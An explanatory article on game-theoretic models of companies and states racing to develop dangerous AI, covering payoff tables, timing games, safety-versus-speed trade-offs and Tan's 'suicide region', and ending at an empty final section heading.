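# Racing to ruin: game-theoretic models of developers competing over a dangerous technology

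## What is a race to ruin, and which games describe it?

A race to ruin is a contest in which rival developers, either companies or states, keep advancing a technology that grows more dangerous as it grows more capable, until a disaster ends the contest for all of them. Economists and political scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models try to explain why developers carry on even when they see the danger and say they would rather slow down. The models are recent and mostly concern artificial intelligence (AI), but they use tools from older work on patents, the timing of investment and fights between animals.

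The heads of two leading AI companies gave a public example in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, he replied "I think so", but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed. The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that Hassabis, on stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a "slightly slower pace", which "would require some coordination". Amodei expected AI to overtake people at everything within perhaps one to two years, and wished that Hassabis's forecast of five to ten were right. But he said Anthropic could not simply slow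 down, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

It is uncertain whether Amodei or Hassabis said the best-known line from that session, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credits Amodei, as do the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Racing to Ruin*. The Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, credits Hassabis, as does a second transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day. The attribution matters little, since both men had already said they would like more time.

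Development did not slow after Davos. By September, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic later delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

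### Payoffs, time and the chance of disaster

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, such as 10 for a company that would earn $10 billion. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face. A developer that chooses to race or stop after seeing which its rival chose has four strategies: always race, always stop, copy the rival, or do the opposite. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It need not be good for anyone. If two developers each get 6 when both race, and either would get 3 by stopping alone, then both racing is an equilibrium, even if each would get 10 when both stop.

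Payoffs arrive over time, and people discount later ones, meaning they value them less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payoff of 100 due in a year is worth about 90 today, and a steady 10 a year forever is worth 10 ÷ 0.10, or 100.

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. With a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of disaster within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. It rises to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. At any constant hazard above zero, the chance approaches 100% if the developers never stop.

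A developer counts a hazard as extra discounting. If λ is 12% a year, that steady 10 a year is worth 10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.12), or about 45, instead of the 100 it was worth without the danger. Fudenberg and Koh discount profits this way and assume that the disaster ends all profits. Their companies therefore have a selfish reason to avoid it, and may stop even if they don't care about the rest of humanity.

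### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each choose once between racing and stopping. If both stop, each gets 10. If one races alone, it gets 15 and the other gets 5. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 10. Any racing also brings a chance of disaster, which would leave both with nothing. The chance is the same whether one or both race, an assumption borrowed from Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model the risk depends only on the leader's capability.

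Suppose the chance of disaster is 10%. Every payoff that involves racing then shrinks by a tenth. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| Disaster chance 10% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 4.5, 13.5 |
| **A races** | 13.5, 4.5 | 9, 9 |

If B stops, A gets 13.5 by racing and 10 by stopping. If B races, A gets 9 by racing and 4.5 by stopping. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 9 each, though they would get 10 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers play it only once, a promise to stop gives little assurance, because each gains by breaking it.

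Now raise the chance of disaster to 40% and change nothing else.

| Disaster chance 40% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (6 against 3), but if B stops, A now does better by stopping too (10 against 9). The game has become a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which both stop and one in which both race. The change happens when the chance of disaster reaches one in three, which cuts the lone racer's payoff from 15 to 10, the same as each developer gets if both stop.

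Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they stop, but they may not reach it. A developer that stops while its rival races gets only 3, so A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to stop too. If the chance of disaster is 60%, that threshold falls to one in three. Greater danger makes joint restraint easier to sustain in this example, but a developer whose rival races still does better by racing, because the danger reduces its payoffs from racing and from stopping in the same proportion.

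Economists have found the same switch in more detailed models. According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game once the harm from AI that does not do what its makers intended exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan doubts that the result helps in practice. He argues that it describes developers who have not yet started, whereas in a race already under way each must take the other's acceleration as given.

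The outcome can also depend on whether developers can see each other's choices. Suppose that A chooses first and B watches. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision and then reasoning back to the one before it. If the chance of disaster is 40%, B will copy whatever A does, so A chooses between 10 for stopping and 6 for racing, and stops. B then stops too, which solves the coordination problem. If the chance is 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and watching doesn't help. B will race whatever A does, so A chooses between 4.5 for stopping and 9 for racing, and races.

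The remarks at Davos leave open which of the two games AI companies are playing. Transformer called their position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone, but that is equally true of a coordination problem. The games differ in how a developer would act if it knew that the others had stopped, and Hassabis's answer to Chang, taken literally, fits a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh read the executives this way. The answer seems to be weak evidence, though, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. Hassabis also risked nothing by giving it, since, as Nonzero pointed out, no one expected his competitors to agree soon.

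Amodei's comments suggest that which game applies may depend on the rival. He saw a need for enforcement with China, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States withheld advanced chips from China, he said, the remaining contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

### Games of timing

A model with a single choice between racing and stopping leaves out timing. In a stopping game, each player chooses when to take one irreversible action. The two main kinds of stopping game differ in whether a player does better by acting before the rival or after.

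A game in which players gain by acting first is a preemption game. The standard example is a company deciding when to adopt a new technology. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), delay may make adoption cheaper, but the company that adopts before its rival can profit at the rival's expense. Reinganum had companies commit to their dates in advance and found that they adopt at different times. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets companies watch each other and respond. With two companies, the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower.

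As an invented example, suppose that the ideal date for the first adopter is month 36, when leading is worth 30, and that each month earlier reduces that value by 1. Coming second is worth 10 no matter when the leader adopts. If A plans to adopt in month 36, B can adopt in month 35 and get 29 instead of 10. A then prefers month 34, and so on back to month 16, when leading is also worth 10 and neither company minds coming second. Adopting 20 months early has eliminated the leader's advantage of 20.

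Fudenberg and Tirole show that the equal split does not always hold in markets with more than two companies. They also show that two companies can avoid this unravelling and adopt late together if the gain from jumping ahead is small enough. In the example, if joint adoption in month 48 were worth 35 to each company, neither would adopt earlier for 30.

Researchers have long studied preemption in patent races, where companies compete to make a discovery first. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that under some conditions a company with a tiny head start can drive its rivals out of the race, unless a rival that is behind can leap into the lead. These older models include no shared disaster, so a company that loses the race forfeits only the prize and what it spent pursuing it.

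In a war of attrition, the player who acts last has an advantage, so each waits for the other to give way. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the biologist John Maynard Smith described this game for animals that compete by display, without physical contact. The animal that persists longer takes the prize, and both animals lose more the longer the contest lasts.

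Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and each animal loses 1 point for every minute it stays. If every animal gave up after exactly 4 minutes, each would win half its contests and gain 1 point on average, but an animal prepared to stay for 5 would win every contest after 4 minutes and gain 6. If every animal stayed for 6 minutes, each would lose 1 point on average, and an animal that left at once would do better. No fixed time is stable. In the stable pattern, each animal gives up at random, at a rate of 10% a minute, however long the contest has already run. The expected gain from staying a little longer then exactly equals the loss. The average contest lasts 5 minutes, so the two animals together lose an average of 10 points, the full value of the prize.

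Announcing one's intentions would not shorten the contest. Maynard Smith observed that if the animal with the lower stated limit had to retreat, each would declare that it meant to go on for ever. A visible difference between the contestants can shorten it, even if the difference has no bearing on their strength. For instance, when latecomers always yield to earlier arrivals, neither side gains by breaking the custom. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that when contestants have private information, such as how hungry each one is, there is generally a continuum of these asymmetric equilibria. Two developers who look alike on paper might therefore behave very differently, and the theory would not predict which of them gives way.

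### Two meanings of "stopping"

In both kinds of game, theorists call the irreversible action "stopping" because it ends a player's wait. When the game is about a dangerous technology, the word can mean nearly opposite things.

In Tan's model, the irreversible act is deploying artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, before the rival does. Deployment is dangerous, but developers who would otherwise hold back deploy sooner because they fear coming second, which makes this a preemption game. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the irreversible act is stopping development, and a developer keeps increasing both its capability and the hazard until it stops. When news of a stop travels slowly, each company would like the other to stop first, so the game is a war of attrition. People call both behaviors racing, although Tan's developers deploy too early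 and Fudenberg and Koh's may stop too late.

One race can pass through both games as the technology advances. While the chance of disaster is low, as in the 10% table, each developer wants to be ahead whatever its rival does, and if a decisive deployment comes within reach, each has reason to deploy first. Once the chance reaches about 40%, each would stop if it knew that the other had. But whoever stops first falls behind until the rival finds out and follows, so each may wait for the other to stop, and the risk of disaster continues while they wait. A smaller prize for the winner would weaken the motive to deploy early. A developer waiting for its rival to stop also needs to learn when the rival has stopped.

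Real developers may have more options than either game allows, since a company that halts a training run can start it again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that choose their speed at every moment and can pause and resume at will. A company then gives up less by pausing, because it can go back to racing if its rival keeps going. For the same reason, a pause is weaker evidence of what the company will do next.

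## How much safety do rivals give up when each decides once?

A developer in the tables above could only race or stop. Real developers also decide how carefully to race, and precautions take time that a less careful rival can use to get ahead. In the simplest models of this pressure, each developer chooses its precautions once, without seeing its rivals' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known of these models, which later researchers have both extended and disputed.

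### Capability minus safety

In this model, several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because their AI is never used.

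A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the developer gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. At 0.5 it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two developers know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by 0.1 and that enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to win as safely as possible. But if it chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.4. This would give the rival almost a 40% chance of success, worth nearly 0.4. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25 to the rival, half of the leader's 50% chance. The rival would therefore overtake, so the leader has to give up safety until the rival no longer gains by overtaking.

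We can find that point for any lead and any enmity. Write s for the leader's safety, d for its lead and e for enmity. To overtake, the rival needs a safety just below s − d, and that is also its expected payoff if it does so. If it holds back, it gets (1 − e) × s. Holding back is at least as good when

s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ d ÷ e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 produces a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 produces a safety of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader takes every precaution. The leader wins in all of these cases, and the danger comes from the precautions it skips to keep its rival from overtaking.

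### More rivals, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case, in which every developer knows all the capabilities, with one in which each developer knows only its own and one in which no developer knows even its own. They thought the last case was close to the AI research of their day, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

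The chances of disaster below come from their formulas, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More developers usually mean more danger. The reason is easiest to see when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. A developer that lowers its safety by 0.01 then raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has. But its lower safety hurts it only if it wins, which happens half the time against one rival and a fifth of the time against four. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm to a developer from cutting safety without reducing the gain.

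As an exception, adding developers can make disaster less likely when each knows only its own capability. Only weak developers take risks in that case, and a weak one is less likely to win against more competitors. If capabilities range up to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two developers to about 0.5% with five.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster. Halving it to 0.5 reduces the two-developer figures in the table from 42% to 23% and from 33% to 19%. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A wider range of capabilities also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities range up to 1 and 23% when they range up to 4. That might be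 a reason to favor technical approaches in which recklessness saves little time.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In the table, two developers who know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, and each piece of knowledge makes them less safe. When capabilities are public, disaster becomes likely whenever the top two developers are close. When capabilities are private, it becomes likely only if every developer is weak, which happens less often if capabilities vary widely. But even in this model, public capabilities are not always more dangerous than private ones. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

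### A race with some luck in it

In this model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their players are two states, and a higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and about 99% of the time when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its value in the older model, which is lead divided by enmity.

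Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk. It lowers risk when two states discover a wide gap, because both can then be careful, and raises it when they discover that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. The harm from close contests outweighs the benefit of wide gaps when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was above about 6. At that level, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. A state that didn't know even its own capability was never more reckless, on average, than one that did.

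This narrows the older warning a good deal. Whether rivals should know more about each other depends on how close they are and how much a small lead is worth, which may be little in a young field.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects of better information with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, sped up the space race by showing the Americans how far the Soviet program had come. They hurried to launch their own satellite, which went up four months later.

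These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are a weak test because Emery-Xu and colleagues offer only one case for each combination of information and gap. The missile case also fits the model imperfectly, since the Americans of 1957 held a false belief about their rival, while states in the model may be uncertain but are never misled.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, both sides may run dangerous tests before either succeeds. Each state's own care then protects it less, because the other's carelessness can still ruin it, so both put less effort into safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on the risk approaches the winner's.

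### Is the danger an artifact of an all-or-nothing prize?

A more basic objection to the 2013 model also involves luck. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, traced the race to the bottom to a sudden jump in the payoffs. A developer just behind its rival can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. However much it fears a disaster, the tiny increase in risk can't outweigh that gain, so it cuts safety, and its rival then has the same reason to do so.

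Without the cliff, a developer has to compare two gradual changes. According to the post, it should move resources from safety to speed only if

A developer gains by cutting safety when the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value it loses if the rival wins.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of safety if they win, and each values the other's success half as much as its own. The right-hand side is then 0.5. If one of them could raise its chance of winning to 55% by lowering its safety to 78%, the left-hand side would be 0.25 (a 2.5% proportional fall in safety divided by a 10% proportional rise in the chance of winning), and it should make the trade. If the same gain lowered its safety to 72%, the left-hand side would be 1, and it should leave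 its safety unchanged. Competition in this version still tempts developers to cut corners, but only when the loss of safety is small enough relative to the gain in the chance of winning.

The cliff also helps explain why ignorance was so safe in the older model. A developer that is unsure of its rival's capability can't tell where the cliff is, so a small cut in safety changes its odds of winning only slightly. A commenter on the post argued that real AI development has few such cliffs, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. Another doubted that this removes the problem, arguing that most of the pressure comes from steady rewards for slightly better AI, since a company with nothing profitable to show can't pay for a large research team.

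The objection seems right about close races, where dividing the lead by enmity gives a safety of nearly zero. But a smooth contest can still be dangerous. Using the payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' smooth contest, we calculate that two exactly matched states would each choose a safety of about 0.37 if enmity is 0.9 and decisiveness is 6. That is far better than zero but still leaves a 63% chance of disaster.

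### When the laggard is the danger

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a dead heat need not be the most dangerous position, although we might expect it to be if safety depends on the size of the lead. In their model, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to reduce its risks. A state that is behind may feel that it can't wait.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, what the laggard does depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind it is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up makes the world more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety and gambles. The shared risk then falls if it draws level, because it no longer needs to gamble. The laggard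 in Armstrong's model never gets to deploy anything, because the leader always gives up enough safety to stay in front.

They also found that safety research can partly undo its own benefit. For example, two states might both consider a weapon with a 30% chance of causing a disaster too dangerous to use. If researchers halve the risk and one state then decides that 15% is acceptable, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. It arises only when safety work persuades a state to use the weapon. If the rivals would have used it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

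### Are more rivals worse?

Most of the 2013 results suggest that fewer developers would be safer. In the model from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a single developer is still safest, but two is the worst number, and each additional developer after that makes the race less reckless.

In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning. But past an unknown threshold, the technology causes a disaster for everyone, so the danger depends entirely on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A developer that is more careful than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers choose the same level of restriction, and the one that most wants to win determines how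 strict that level can be.

Suppose that the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a disaster, and that risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If strength has a moderate influence on who wins, Polborn's formula gives about a 7% chance of disaster with two developers, 4% with five and 3% with ten. If strength has ten times as much influence, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. These figures are for the best equilibria. Every developer being totally reckless is always an equilibrium too, because no developer can reduce the risk on its own.

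Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models treat the losers differently. In the 2013 model, a developer's carelessness can ruin it only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. Polborn assumes that every developer ends up with a working product, and that a disaster caused by any of them destroys them all. Going too far then harms a developer just as much against nine rivals as against one, but a little extra strength is less likely to decide the contest, so each developer is more cautious when it has more rivals. This result also depends on everyone facing the same hidden threshold. If each developer's technology could fail independently, every additional developer would add another chance of disaster, which could easily outweigh the gain in caution.

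Naudé and Dimitri (2018) found in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that only the most competitive teams would enter a winner-takes-all race, so the number of rivals is unlikely to become very large.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors changed the assumptions and got a different answer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster, but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

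A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Each company gets an equal share of a fixed pool of resources and splits it between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster is the fraction of its own resources that it spent on safety. Only a safe victory is worth anything. A company with no rivals has no reason to hurry. Two companies would each spend a third of their resources on speed. If one of them raised that to 40%, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 55%, but its chance of avoiding disaster if it won would fall from 67% to 60%, so its overall chance of a safe victory would drop slightly. Five companies would each spend 44% on speed.

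Size makes the difference because a large company's extra spending on speed competes partly with what it already spends. If a company that accounts for half of the industry's spending on speed doubles its own spending, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 67%, while a company that accounts for a tenth nearly doubles its chance, from 10% to 18%, by doing the same.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does so. In smaller markets, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI.

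An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to its rival, and that a disaster is worth −20 to every company, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is 20%, achieving AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the chance is 40%, it is worth −2, and each company would rather that nobody got there. But a company that drops out while its rival carries on still faces a 40% chance of losing 20, which is worth −8. If it stays in and wins half the time, it can expect −5, so it stays in, and so does its rival. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that companies would race in such a position "because other firms are racing."

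Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. Rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each company, so supporting them can be self-interested. That is plausible, but the executives' behavior doesn't show which side of the critical size the industry is on, because a company that expected to profit from AGI might also want rules that slowed its rivals.

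Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical size. With fewer companies than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies spend some of them on safety, so restricting computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The three economists also found that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to take more care.

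### What a single choice leaves out

According to UChicago Harris, a company could have a similar effect by convincingly committing itself to slower and safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. This works only if they learn of the commitment before they choose. When all developers choose once, at the same time, none can reward a rival's care or respond to its carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues described a process in which teams keep lowering their safety little by little as the others do the same, but they calculated only the safety levels at which it ends.

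Timing alone can change the result. It did so in the earlier table with a 40% chance of disaster, once B could see A's choice before making its own. Polborn notes that if the developers in his model chose in turn, total recklessness would no longer be an equilibrium and only the safest outcome would remain.

A model in which each rival decides once also assumes that the stakes stay the same throughout the race, though in practice they may change. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their findings on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then greatly increased its spending. A state that had chosen its precautions in 1939 would have wanted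 to reconsider them three years later, and by then it would also have wanted to know what its rival was doing.

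## Does a worse catastrophe deter the race to deploy first?

Tan, a finance researcher, argues that the size of the disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy, using a model of a race to deploy AGI that he first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026. His result holds only for a developer that is sure its rival will deploy if it does not. A worse disaster does deter a developer that has doubts about this, as we might expect from economists' long-standing argument that waiting is valuable when a decision is risky and irreversible.

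### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a company that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. Waiting is worth $86 more because the company avoids building a factory that would lose money.

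Now suppose the price might fall to zero instead of to $50. The expected profit from building now drops to $50, but waiting is still worth $386, because the company wouldn't build after either fall. A worse bad outcome therefore gives the company a stronger reason to wait. Economists call the chance to invest later a real option, by analogy with the financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price.

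A rival can take that option away. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) describes two companies competing for an asset that goes entirely to whichever invests first. Each would like to invest just before the other, so they invest as soon as the expected profit rises above zero. Competition destroys the value of waiting, but neither company invests at an expected loss, because a company that comes second loses nothing.

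### How the shared loss cancels

Tan's developers are two states, and if the winner's AGI causes a disaster, the loser suffers it too. *The Suicide Region*, the first version of Tan's paper, offered this as the explanation for why the United States and China were speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it might end in catastrophe.

Write V for the value of AGI that works, I for the cost of deploying it, D for a state's loss in a disaster and q for the probability that deployment is safe. S is the share of V that goes to the follower, the state that doesn't deploy first. The expected payoffs are

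Leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

Follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

To find the point at which a state is indifferent between leading and following, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected loss, (1 − q) × D, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q).

This is the preemption threshold, the value of AGI above which a state would rather lead than follow. The threshold does not depend on D.

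Suppose AGI is worth 100, and deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe. Each state loses 300 in a disaster, and the follower gets none of AGI's value. Leading is then worth 50 − 150 − 10, or −110, and following is worth −150. The table also shows what happens if the disaster is twice as bad.

| | D = 300 | D = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from leading | −110 | −260 |
| Payoff from following | −150 | −300 |
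| Preemption threshold | 20 | 20 |
| Break-even threshold | 320 | 620 |

Doubling D lowers the leader's and the follower's payoffs by another 150 each, so leading is still better by 40. The break-even threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold, is the value AGI must have before the leader can expect a gain. It rises with D because the prize has to make up for a larger expected loss.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, a state would rather deploy first than come second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. In the example the region runs from 20 to 320, and doubling D extends it to 620. (Proposition 3 of Tan's revised paper subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, so its formula implies that the region shrinks, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.) Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating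 the AGI Race*, worked out when such a region exists. If the follower gets nothing, any expected loss from a disaster creates one. If the follower gets a fifth of the value, D has to be more than about 7 in our example, which is still small compared with the prize of 100.

The cancellation requires only that each state would lose the same amount in a disaster whether it led or followed. Even if one state would lose 300 and the other 3,000, both would still have a preemption threshold of 20. Tan proposes two remedies, a liability that falls only on the leader and a larger share for the follower. Both make leading less attractive relative to following.

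A disaster can be worse because it is bigger or more likely, but only its size cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the chance of safe deployment fell from 50% to 5%, the preemption threshold would rise from 20 to 200. With AGI worth 100, leading would then yield −290 and following −285, so a state would prefer to come second. The likelier disaster deters the state only because it leaves almost no chance of winning the prize.

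Even a state that waited until it could break even would deploy too early for the two states taken together, because it would ignore its rival's share of the risk. Tan calculates the value at which their combined payoff reaches zero, which is 620 in the example. It would be higher if the calculation included losses to the rest of the world.

### If neither state deploys

Tan compares leading with following but gives no payoff if neither state deploys. If we set that payoff at 0, it is far better than −110, and a state then does best by deploying only if it expects its rival to deploy. This comparison and the reasoning that follows from it are ours.

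Suppose a state thinks that if it holds back, its rival will deploy with probability p. Deploying is worth −110 and holding back is worth −150 × p, so deploying is better only if p is above 73%. That threshold rises to 87% if D doubles to 600, and to 97% if D is 3,000. A worse disaster therefore deters a state that has some doubt about whether its rival will deploy. D has no effect on the decision only when p is 100%.

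Tan assumes the rival will deploy because he thinks the race is already under way. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he described the alternative to racing as "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". But a rival that develops AGI quickly might not deploy a system with an even chance of causing a disaster, because it too would lose 110 by deploying when nobody else was going to.

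Two changes to the example would help Tan's case. His formula gives the follower a payoff of zero if the leader's AGI works, although he argues that defeat would be a calamity. If the payoff from defeat were −50, following would be worth −175, and a state would deploy if it thought its rival more than 63% likely to do so. More rivals would also make deployment easier to justify. With four rivals deciding independently, each would need only a 28% chance of deploying for the chance that at least one deployed to reach 73%.

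The companies that race at an expected loss in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in a similar trap. A catastrophe would affect them "whether they're in the market or not", as Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

If neither state wants to deploy today, fear of the rival can start a race only if a state believes that someone will eventually deploy. In the earlier example of two companies adopting a new technology, the unravelling started from month 36, when adopting first was worthwhile in its own right, but there is no such date inside the suicide region.

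Progress in safety could create that belief. Tan assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research, but by less and less. If two years of research had brought it to 50%, for instance, four years would bring it to 75% and six to about 88%. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 300, deployment would break even at about 78%, a little over two years from now. If both states foresaw this, each would want to deploy shortly before the other, even at a small expected loss, and the deployment date could gradually move earlier.

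Expecting a rival to deploy much later isn't a reason to deploy now, though. A state that knew its rival would deploy in exactly a year could expect −106 if it let the rival go first, slightly better than the −110 from deploying now, because the rival's system would be safer by then. Deploying a month before the rival would be better still, at −56. The pressure to deploy immediately comes from believing that the rival is about to deploy.

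Weeds found that a company might invest early only because it fears that its rival will. In the full version of the model, the company that invests second can still win, and leading may never be as valuable as a joint delay. In that case, a joint delay and a race driven by this fear are both equilibria. Weeds called the race "attack as a means of defence" and thought it somewhat irrational, since both companies would do better by waiting.

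Tan's own discussion of monitoring also suggests that beliefs about the rival are decisive. He accepts that a state could safely wait, even inside the suicide region, if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy. He adds that monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a state that learned its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system.

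### When holding back reduces the risk

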